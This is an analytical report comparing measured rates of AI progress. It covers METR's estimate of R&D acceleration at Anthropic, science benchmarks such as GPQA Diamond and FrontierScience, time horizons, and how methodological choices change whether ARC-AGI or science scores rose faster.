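There is good evidence against a single line on the first three measures, because it failed to predict data it was not fitted to. The evidence for any particular replacement is weaker. Several of the accelerating curves predicted about as well as the split, so Epoch does not commit to a growth rate. Their forecasts differ greatly, since the split implies a steady pace from now on, while the hyperbolic curve implies infinite capability on a particular date. The split also benefits from hindsight, because nobody in early 2024 knew that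 reasoning models would be the right place to divide the data. "Reasoning" also covers several changes that arrived within months of each other, including more computation per answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.

WeirdML could be the exception because developers have not trained models for such restricted conditions. Progress on it may also have accelerated without being detected, since the test has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. The three measures that showed acceleration consist largely of programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

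### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, addresses the same question for one company's models, including some it had not released. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, called the AECI. METR estimates that this index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*).

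Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists results from other ways of doing the analysis. The 1.7 figure comes from Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model, according to Infobae.

| Basis of the estimate | New rate divided by old rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
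| Earlier estimate, without the newest unreleased models | 1.7 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Range across alternative choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR's overall judgement for well-specified tasks | About 2, possibly 1.3 or 3 |

Reasonable changes to the analysis produced estimates of 1.4 and 1.1, both outside the confidence interval. The choice of method here adds more uncertainty at the lower end than the scatter in the data does, and METR's own range of 1.3 to 3 is better to quote than the confidence interval.

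METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Under the first explanation, part of the speed-up comes from a denominator that is too small. Infobae reports a similar caveat from METR, that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it could exaggerate general improvement. But METR may be underestimating the acceleration if AI is taking over more of the research and speeding it up further.

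A sudden jump could produce about the same ratio as a faster trend. Suppose an index rises steadily by 14 points a year, apart from a single seven-point jump halfway through the last year. A line fitted to that year has a slope of 24.5 points a year, or 1.75 times the old rate, although the underlying pace never changed. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that a single jump at Claude Mythos, with no other change in pace, could explain the public models alone, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out. The case for a lasting change therefore rests on a few models that finished training between July and October 2026.

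METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, while other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, partly because one person's speed-up does not carry over to the whole company.

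Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, the cuts limited how METR could present more detailed estimates, and members of its team disagreed. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), that the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but the public has to rely on its word for the estimate because nobody outside can refit the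 curve with a different break date or without the unreleased models.

The interval's width matters in practice because one of Anthropic's safety thresholds involves a doubling of the rate of progress, and the interval, 1.5 to 2.8, includes values above and below two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, and also considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold by then.

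## Science tests and general reasoning tests compared

GPQA Diamond tests science, the ARC-AGI puzzles test abstract reasoning, and Humanity's Last Exam covers the sciences, mathematics and the humanities. Comparing how fast AI is progressing in science and in general reasoning therefore starts with choosing tests to represent each.

The division follows psychology's distinction between crystallised intelligence, the use of learned knowledge and skills on familiar kinds of problems, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new kinds of problems from a few examples. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveys 82 approaches to the ARC tests and classes the puzzles as tests of fluid intelligence. According to *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2024), solvers need only concepts that children typically acquire before the age of four, such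 as objects and simple arithmetic.

The two kinds of test overlap. A GPQA question usually takes several steps of reasoning as well as knowledge of the field. Puzzle solvers also benefit from practice. The winners of the 2025 ARC competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial training examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which Vahdati and colleagues take as evidence that AI reasoning still depends on knowledge.

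The total score on Humanity's Last Exam cannot be used to measure progress in either science or general reasoning, because mathematics results alone can change it. For example, o3-mini outscored o1 mostly because of the mathematics questions. Calculating a rate of progress in science from this exam would require each model's scores by subject.

### The spread within science

A model can score very differently on two science tests. OpenAI's FrontierScience, released in December 2025, has an olympiad set and a research set. The olympiad set has 100 questions written by 42 former medallists and national coaches, each with a short answer that a grader can check. The research set has 60 open-ended problems written by 45 scientists, and OpenAI estimates that each should take at least three to five hours. GPT-5 grades the research answers against a ten-point rubric. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2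 tops OpenAI's new FrontierScience test but struggles with real research problems*, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the olympiad set and 25% on the research set.

The next table shows the annual pace on both sets and on GPQA Diamond, calculated from the scores of GPT-4o (May 2024) and GPT-5.2 (December 2025).

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience, olympiad | 12% | 77% | 41 | 2.0 |
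| GPQA Diamond | 49% | 92% | 27 | 1.6 (1.8 if corrected for guessing) |
| FrontierScience, research | Under 1% | 25% | 15 to 16 | At least 2.2 |

When the same two models are compared on all three science tests, the research problems show the slowest progress in percentage points but the fastest in log-odds, because going from under 1% to 25% multiplies the odds of success by at least 33.

Most of the research gain came before the autumn of 2025. GPT-5 scored 25% in August, GPT-5.1 dropped to about 19%, and GPT-5.2 only matched GPT-5. The six-point drop amounts to fewer than four of the 60 problems, and changing GPT-5.2's reasoning effort moved its research score by seven points, so these scores can't distinguish a real pause from slow progress. Another weakness is that GPT-5 grades the answers and may favour those that resemble its own.

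Scores vary even more widely across other science tests. Stanford HAI reports that the best models beat human chemists on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but score below 20% on ReplicationBench, which requires reproducing the results of astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a test of research tasks, the best AI agent scored 38.8%, compared with 83.5% for PhD experts. Most of these tests are too new to have several years of results, so they show how uneven performance is but not how fast it is improving. The rate of progress on GPQA Diamond, which consists of exam questions, may be a poor guide to the rate of progress in research.

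### Human working time in several domains

METR's time horizons measure models by how long tasks take people, a unit that does not depend on benchmark scores. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* applied this measure to nine existing benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond, mathematics competitions, programming contests, computer use and video questions. METR ran almost no new tests and combined published scores with estimates of how long each task takes a person. It then fitted its usual curve, with an allowance for guessing, and drew a trend through the record-setting models. For self-driving, it instead used the distance that Tesla cars cover before the driver takes over.

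| Domain | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and programming | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use with a mouse or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |

Science therefore looked much like mathematics and software in both level and pace. But the range of doubling times is broad, so the grouping could hide large differences between its members. A horizon that doubles every six months grows fourfold in a year, while one that doubles every two months grows 64-fold.

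The task lengths are also rough estimates. For the MATH benchmark, one METR researcher timed himself on 28 problems, and for the programming contests he relied on his memory of practising for job interviews. Where only a model's total score was available, METR assumed that success falls with task length at the same rate as on its own tasks. When METR tested this shortcut on those tasks, the resulting horizons were within a factor of two of the originals.

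For GPQA Diamond, METR had scores for each question and the times that two experts had noted for it. The times predicted GPT-4 Turbo's failures fairly well but hardly predicted those of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did about as well on long questions as on short ones. When length barely affects a model's success, its time horizon (the length at which it would fail half the time) is extrapolated from little evidence. METR warns that such horizons are not robust, so the science trend is least reliable for the strongest models.

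METR did not measure ARC-AGI, so its study cannot be used to compare science with abstract reasoning. It listed such puzzles as future work and noted that designers had built some of them to be harder for AI than for people. Time horizons on those puzzles would be short partly because of that design. METR also suspects that researchers publish benchmarks in fields where progress is about to happen, which would make progress look fast across the whole sample. It still describes the trends in other domains as similarly exponential, but at very different levels.

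### An index with four abilities

A capability index from the summer of 2026 includes both science tests and general reasoning tests. It extends the Epoch Capabilities Index by giving each model four ability scores instead of one overall score. Each benchmark has a difficulty, a fixed score for guessing, and four weights that set how much each ability counts. To calculate a model's expected score on a benchmark, the index takes the weighted sum of the model's abilities, subtracts the difficulty, and puts the result through the usual S-shaped curve. The fit is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each ability.

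The index also treats nine groups of people as test-takers, from average humans to committees of experts, which is why it uses more than one ability. Most people do well on ARC-AGI and poorly on GPQA, while many models do the opposite, and no single ranking can produce both patterns. The version with one ability had to leave out ARC-AGI and seven other tests that people find easy.

The builders named the four abilities after the tests that depend on them most:

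- Fluid intelligence: both versions of the ARC puzzles and a test of simple visual physics.
- Scientific knowledge and reasoning: chemistry and biology tests, the science parts of GPQA, and FrontierMath.
- Agentic capabilities: long tasks such as software work.
- Older question-answering tests, on which nobody has run the newest models.

FrontierMath's place in the second group is a reminder that the fit, not the subject label, decides which tests belong together.

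In most runs of the fit, the best models ranked higher than every human group on the science ability. On fluid intelligence, they ranked higher than average people, about level with skilled generalists, and below experts. Extending the recent trend in a straight line, the builders expect models to reach the experts' level on fluid intelligence by spring 2027 and the top performers' level by mid-2028.

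The data are too sparse to support much of this without extra assumptions. Only 6% of the possible scores exist, about six per test-taker, and the fit has to estimate four abilities from them. Repeated runs without those assumptions settled on different sets of abilities. The builders therefore required experts to be at least as good as generalists at everything, and nudged the estimates for each new release in a model family above those for its predecessor. With both assumptions, all ten runs found the same four abilities, but four of the ten placed the human groups differently, with the best models still below average people on fluid intelligence.

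The science result needs even more care. It places every model since 2023 above the human groups, yet on GPQA Diamond, Claude 2 scored 35% in July 2023 and the experts scored 81.2%. The high placement must come largely from other tests, such as a chemistry test on which PhD chemists scored 43% and the best model scored 81%. The builders say that these tests reward broad recall more than scientific ability. The index's figure for non-experts on GPQA Diamond, 22%, is lower than the score expected from guessing, partly because of how the questions were selected.

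The index supports treating science and general reasoning as separate abilities, because it predicted held-out scores far better with four abilities than with one. A model's science results are therefore only a limited guide to how it will do on puzzles. The index does not show which ability is growing faster, because its four scales share no common unit.

### The record of the four tests

ARC-AGI-1 has the longest record. In its first competition, in 2020, the winning program scored 20% on the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written grid operations. GPT-3 scored 0% on the public ones, and no competition entry based on deep learning got above 1%. By the end of 2023, the best score was 33%. (Vahdati and colleagues put it below 20% until 2024, but the 33% comes from the organisers, who ran the tests.)

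In 2024, teams had success with test-time training, which adjusts a language model's weights on the examples in each puzzle before the model answers. The best private score reached 55.5% that November. Chollet and colleagues list much lower scores for general-purpose models that simply answered the puzzles: 5% for GPT-4o, 14% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 18% for o1-preview.

A month later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reported that OpenAI's preview of o3 scored 75.7% at about $26 per puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, at about $4,560 per puzzle. OpenAI had trained the preview on three quarters of the public training puzzles and never released that version. The o3 it released in April 2025 scored 53% at medium effort.

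The table tracks the best score on each test. For ARC-AGI-1, it lists the best score by any system separately from the best score by a general-purpose model, because the GPQA Diamond record includes only general-purpose models.

| Date | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | ARC-AGI-1, any system | ARC-AGI-1, general-purpose models | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Not yet published | Not yet published | 20% | 0% | Not yet published |
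| End of 2023 | 42% | Not yet published | 33% | Near 0% | Not yet published |
| Mid-2024 | 54% | Not yet published | 43% | 14% | Not yet published |
| November 2024 | 62% | Not yet published | 55.5% | 18% | Not yet published |
| January 2025 | 77% | 8.0% | 87.5% | 87.5% | Not yet published |
| May 2025 | 84% | No comparable score | 87.5% | 87.5% | 3.0% |
| December 2025 | 93% | 38.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% | 54.2% |
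| February 2026 | 95.5% | No comparable score | 96% | 96% | 84.6% |

Each column combines scores that are not strictly comparable. The early ARC-AGI-1 results for specialised systems come from 100 private puzzles, and the later ones come from a different set of 100, which the organisers call semi-private because it has been exposed to outside companies' models. The GPQA Diamond column uses Epoch AI's runs up to mid-2025, Stanford HAI's figure for the end of that year, and a score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from *GPQA Diamond*, a results page by the model-testing company Vals AI. Vals AI's and Epoch's scores for Grok 4, the last record in Epoch's series, differ by only about one point, so combining the sources introduces little error.

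Both GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1 were close to their ceilings by February 2026. Vals AI has since stopped running GPQA Diamond on new models. The top five models in its results are within 1.5 points of each other, a difference of three questions. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, less than a point higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview seven months earlier.

The comparable scores for Humanity's Last Exam end in 2025. AI Stats' *humanitys last exam*, a collection of published scores, lists 64.7% for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, but that score was self-reported by Anthropic and the model used tools. Adding it to a series of scores from models without tools would count any gain from the tools as progress in the models.

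### The rates under each choice

The next table shows how much each choice changes the result. All figures are gains per year. First competence means the first score more than a tenth of the way from guessing to the ceiling. Human parity is 81.2% on GPQA Diamond, 75% on ARC-AGI-2, and 77% on ARC-AGI-1, where 77% is the average score of paid online workers on the public puzzles. The gain to parity is counted only up to the human score, even if the model that reached parity scored higher. The latest scores are from February 2026, except the one for Humanity's Last Exam, which is from the end of 2025.

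| Start, end and unit | GPQA Diamond | Humanity's Last Exam | ARC-AGI-1, any system | ARC-AGI-1, general-purpose models | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publication to latest score, points | 23 | 32 | 15 | 15 | 109 |
| Publication to human parity, points | 28 | No human score | 15 | 15 | 96 |
| First competence to latest score, points | 23 | 27 | 13 | 50 | Start unknown |
| First competence to human parity, points | 27 | No human score | 12 | 126 | Start unknown |
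| First competence to latest score, chance-corrected points | 31 | 34 to 44 | 13 | 50 | Start unknown |
| Publication to latest score, log-odds | 1.5 | 2.1 | Undefined | Undefined | 6.9 |
| First competence to latest score, log-odds | 1.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 3.0 | Start unknown |
| First competence to latest score, chance-corrected log-odds | 1.8 | 2.0 to 2.2 | 0.8 | 3.0 | Start unknown |

Several cells in the table have no number. ARC-AGI-1 has no log-odds rate from publication because its starting score is assumed to be 0%, which has infinite log-odds. ARC-AGI-2 has no rate from 10% because the best score passed that level on an unknown date between May 2025 and November 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6%. That uncertainty is too large for a rise that took nine months. The ARC-AGI-2 rates from publication start with the score of 3.0% in May 2025, two months after the test came out.

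The figures for Humanity's Last Exam are minimums, because they assume that models reached each year's best score only on the last day of the year. Its column gives ranges because the test's ceiling is uncertain, somewhere between 67% and 85%. This uncertainty also makes it impossible to date the end of the rise. The end point, nine tenths of the range, is 61% with the lowest ceiling and 77% with the highest, so Claude Mythos Preview's score of 64.7% with tools could be past it or well short of it.

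The rates also contain errors. The ARC-AGI-1 rate for general-purpose models starts from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 14%, or 14 of 100 puzzles, with one attempt at each. The standard rules allow two attempts. A second attempt could at most have doubled the score, and starting from 28% would lower the rate from 50 points a year to 41, still above any rate for GPQA Diamond.

### Which choices reverse the order

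For general-purpose models only, the choice of starting point changes whether GPQA Diamond or ARC-AGI-1 scores rose faster. Measured from publication, scores rose by 23 points a year on GPQA Diamond and 15 on ARC-AGI-1. Measured from first competence, they rose by 23 points a year on GPQA Diamond and 50 on ARC-AGI-1. The publication rate for ARC-AGI-1 includes more than four years in which these models solved almost nothing. GPQA Diamond has no such period, because models could already answer some of its questions when it was published.

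The choice of which systems to count has just as large an effect. If specialised programs count, first competence on ARC-AGI-1 moves back to 2020 and the rate falls from 50 points a year to 13, again below the rate for GPQA Diamond. If combinations of systems also count, the rate is only about 7 points a year, because all the 2020 entries together could solve 49% of the private puzzles and ARC Prize reports that a combination of low-cost entries could solve 81% in December 2024. The right rule depends on the question. Counting every system measures how well people can automate the puzzles, while counting only general-purpose models measures what those models can do without a custom-built solver. Counting only general-purpose models is fairer here because nobody builds special programs for GPQA Diamond.

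Whether science or reasoning scores rose faster also depends on a third choice, which test represents reasoning. Measured from each test's publication, scores rose more slowly on ARC-AGI-1 than on GPQA Diamond, but more than four times as fast on ARC-AGI-2 as on GPQA Diamond, although the two ARC tests share a format and a designer. Scores on SimpleBench, a test of common sense that people find easy, rose at about the same pace as those on GPQA Diamond. In Epoch AI's table, the best SimpleBench score rose 34 points between June 2024 and June 2025, from 28% to 62%, while the best GPQA Diamond score rose 31 points, from 54% to 85%.

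The choice of unit also matters for SimpleBench, which gained more points than GPQA Diamond (34 against 31) but less in log-odds (1.4 against 1.6). Changing the unit can change which test shows faster progress when two rates are this close, or when the scores cover different parts of the range, as on FrontierScience.

Between GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-1, though, the choice of unit affects only the size of the gap. After correcting for guessing, general-purpose models went from 13% to 94% on GPQA Diamond in 31 months and from 14% to 96% on ARC-AGI-1 in 20 months. Because the scores cover nearly the same range, progress on ARC-AGI-1 was faster in any unit. The correction changes only the GPQA Diamond rate, raising it from 23 to 31 points a year and closing part of the gap.

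Ending the measurement at human parity instead of near the ceiling does not reverse the order either, but it greatly changes one figure. The rate of 126 points a year for general-purpose models on ARC-AGI-1 depends entirely on the o3 preview, which passed 77% six months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out. If that unreleased and very expensive run is excluded, models reached parity by December 2025 at the latest, when GPT-5.2 Pro scored 90.5%, and the rate is at least 43 points a year. When a single run can change a rate this much, a note should accompany the rate to say so.

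### Explaining what remains

In the fairest comparison, general-purpose models took 31 months to make the same gain on the science questions that they made in 20 months on the puzzles. Reasoning ability may have grown faster, but features of the tests could also explain the difference.

Difficulty is the first of these, because scores rise faster on a test whose items are close together in difficulty. The two ARC tests show how large this effect might be. In the spring of 2025, the released o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, and the best score on ARC-AGI-2 was 3.0%. By February 2026, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 96% on ARC-AGI-1 and 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2. Those gains are 3.1 and 5.2 in log-odds, so ARC-AGI-2 scores rose 1.7 times as much over roughly the same period. If both tests measure the same ability, that ratio is due only to differences between the tests, and it is slightly larger than the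 ratio of 31 to 20 months, which is 1.55. A difference in how steeply scores rise with ability could therefore explain the whole gap between science and puzzle tests.

Some independent evidence suggests that the distribution of difficulty differs between the ARC tests. Vahdati and colleagues describe a wide range in ARC-AGI-1, from simple transformations that more than 90% of systems solve to multi-step puzzles that fewer than 10% solve. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) mentions that the designers normalised the distribution of difficulty in ARC-AGI-2. But nobody has estimated the steepness of GPQA Diamond and the ARC tests from item-level results of the same models, which would be needed to measure any difference between them.

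Correcting for guessing does not remove every effect of the answer format. Partial knowledge still earns points on GPQA's four-option questions, while an ARC answer with one wrong cell in the grid earns nothing. Partial ability therefore raises GPQA scores early and makes them rise more gradually, whereas ARC scores stay near zero for longer and then climb quickly, which fits the observed pattern.

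Selection affects ARC-AGI-2 in the same direction. Its designers, who had been working on it since 2022, made its tasks require longer chains of steps and resist brute-force search. Some of the later gain may be a rebound from starting scores that this design lowered. This explanation is weaker for ARC-AGI-1, which dates from 2019, before the language models in question existed. GPQA Diamond's questions were selected using people's answers, not models', which may be why models scored well above guessing from the start.

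Training matters too, and it probably favours the puzzles because a computer can generate new grid puzzles and check the answers without limit. One collection used for the 2024 competition had 400,000 puzzles. New graduate-level science questions need experts to write and verify them. *ARC-AGI-3* credits the winning 2025 score of 24% to generated data and test-time training, and OpenAI used ARC training puzzles for its o3 preview. ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the jump in its score the training explains. The flat scores on FrontierScience's research problems in late 2025 also fit the idea that models improve fastest where answers are easy to check, although 60 problems are weak evidence.

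In these records, score gains from higher spending could be mistaken for gains from training or ability. The o3 preview gained 12 points from 172 times as much computation. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% under the 2025 competition's tight spending limit, while a system built on Gemini 3 Pro scored 54% at $30 per puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues calculate that the cost per puzzle fell 390-fold in a year, from $4,500 for o3 to $12 for GPT-5.2, though they attribute much of the drop to running fewer attempts in parallel. Higher spending affects GPQA Diamond scores less, since a model answers each question once.

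As language models grew, they learned a great deal of science before they got much better at unfamiliar puzzles, which is the clearest sign of a real difference in ability. Between GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, scores on GPQA Diamond rose from 28% to 49%. On ARC-AGI-1, general-purpose models improved only from 0% with GPT-3 to 5% with GPT-4o, although Chollet and colleagues note that developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000 in roughly that period. All-or-nothing scoring may have hidden some progress on the puzzles, but it is unlikely to have hidden as much as the science questions showed.

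Scores on both tests then rose sharply in the second half of 2024, as OpenAI introduced its reasoning models. The best GPQA Diamond score went from 54% to 77%, and the best ARC-AGI-1 score for a general-purpose model went from 14% to 75.7%, even at the lower level of computation. The released version of o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, which is a safer figure to use and still three times o1-preview's score. The two gains probably share a cause. Reasoning at length seems to have helped much more on puzzles that models mostly could not solve than on questions they could already answer about half the time.

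The evidence that models gained knowledge first and learned to solve puzzles later is considerably stronger than the evidence that one ability now grows faster than the other. Settling the second question would require tests that differ in subject but not in format. Running a version of GPQA Diamond without answer options on every model back to GPT-4 would show how much of the slow rise in scores is due to the science and how much to the multiple-choice format.
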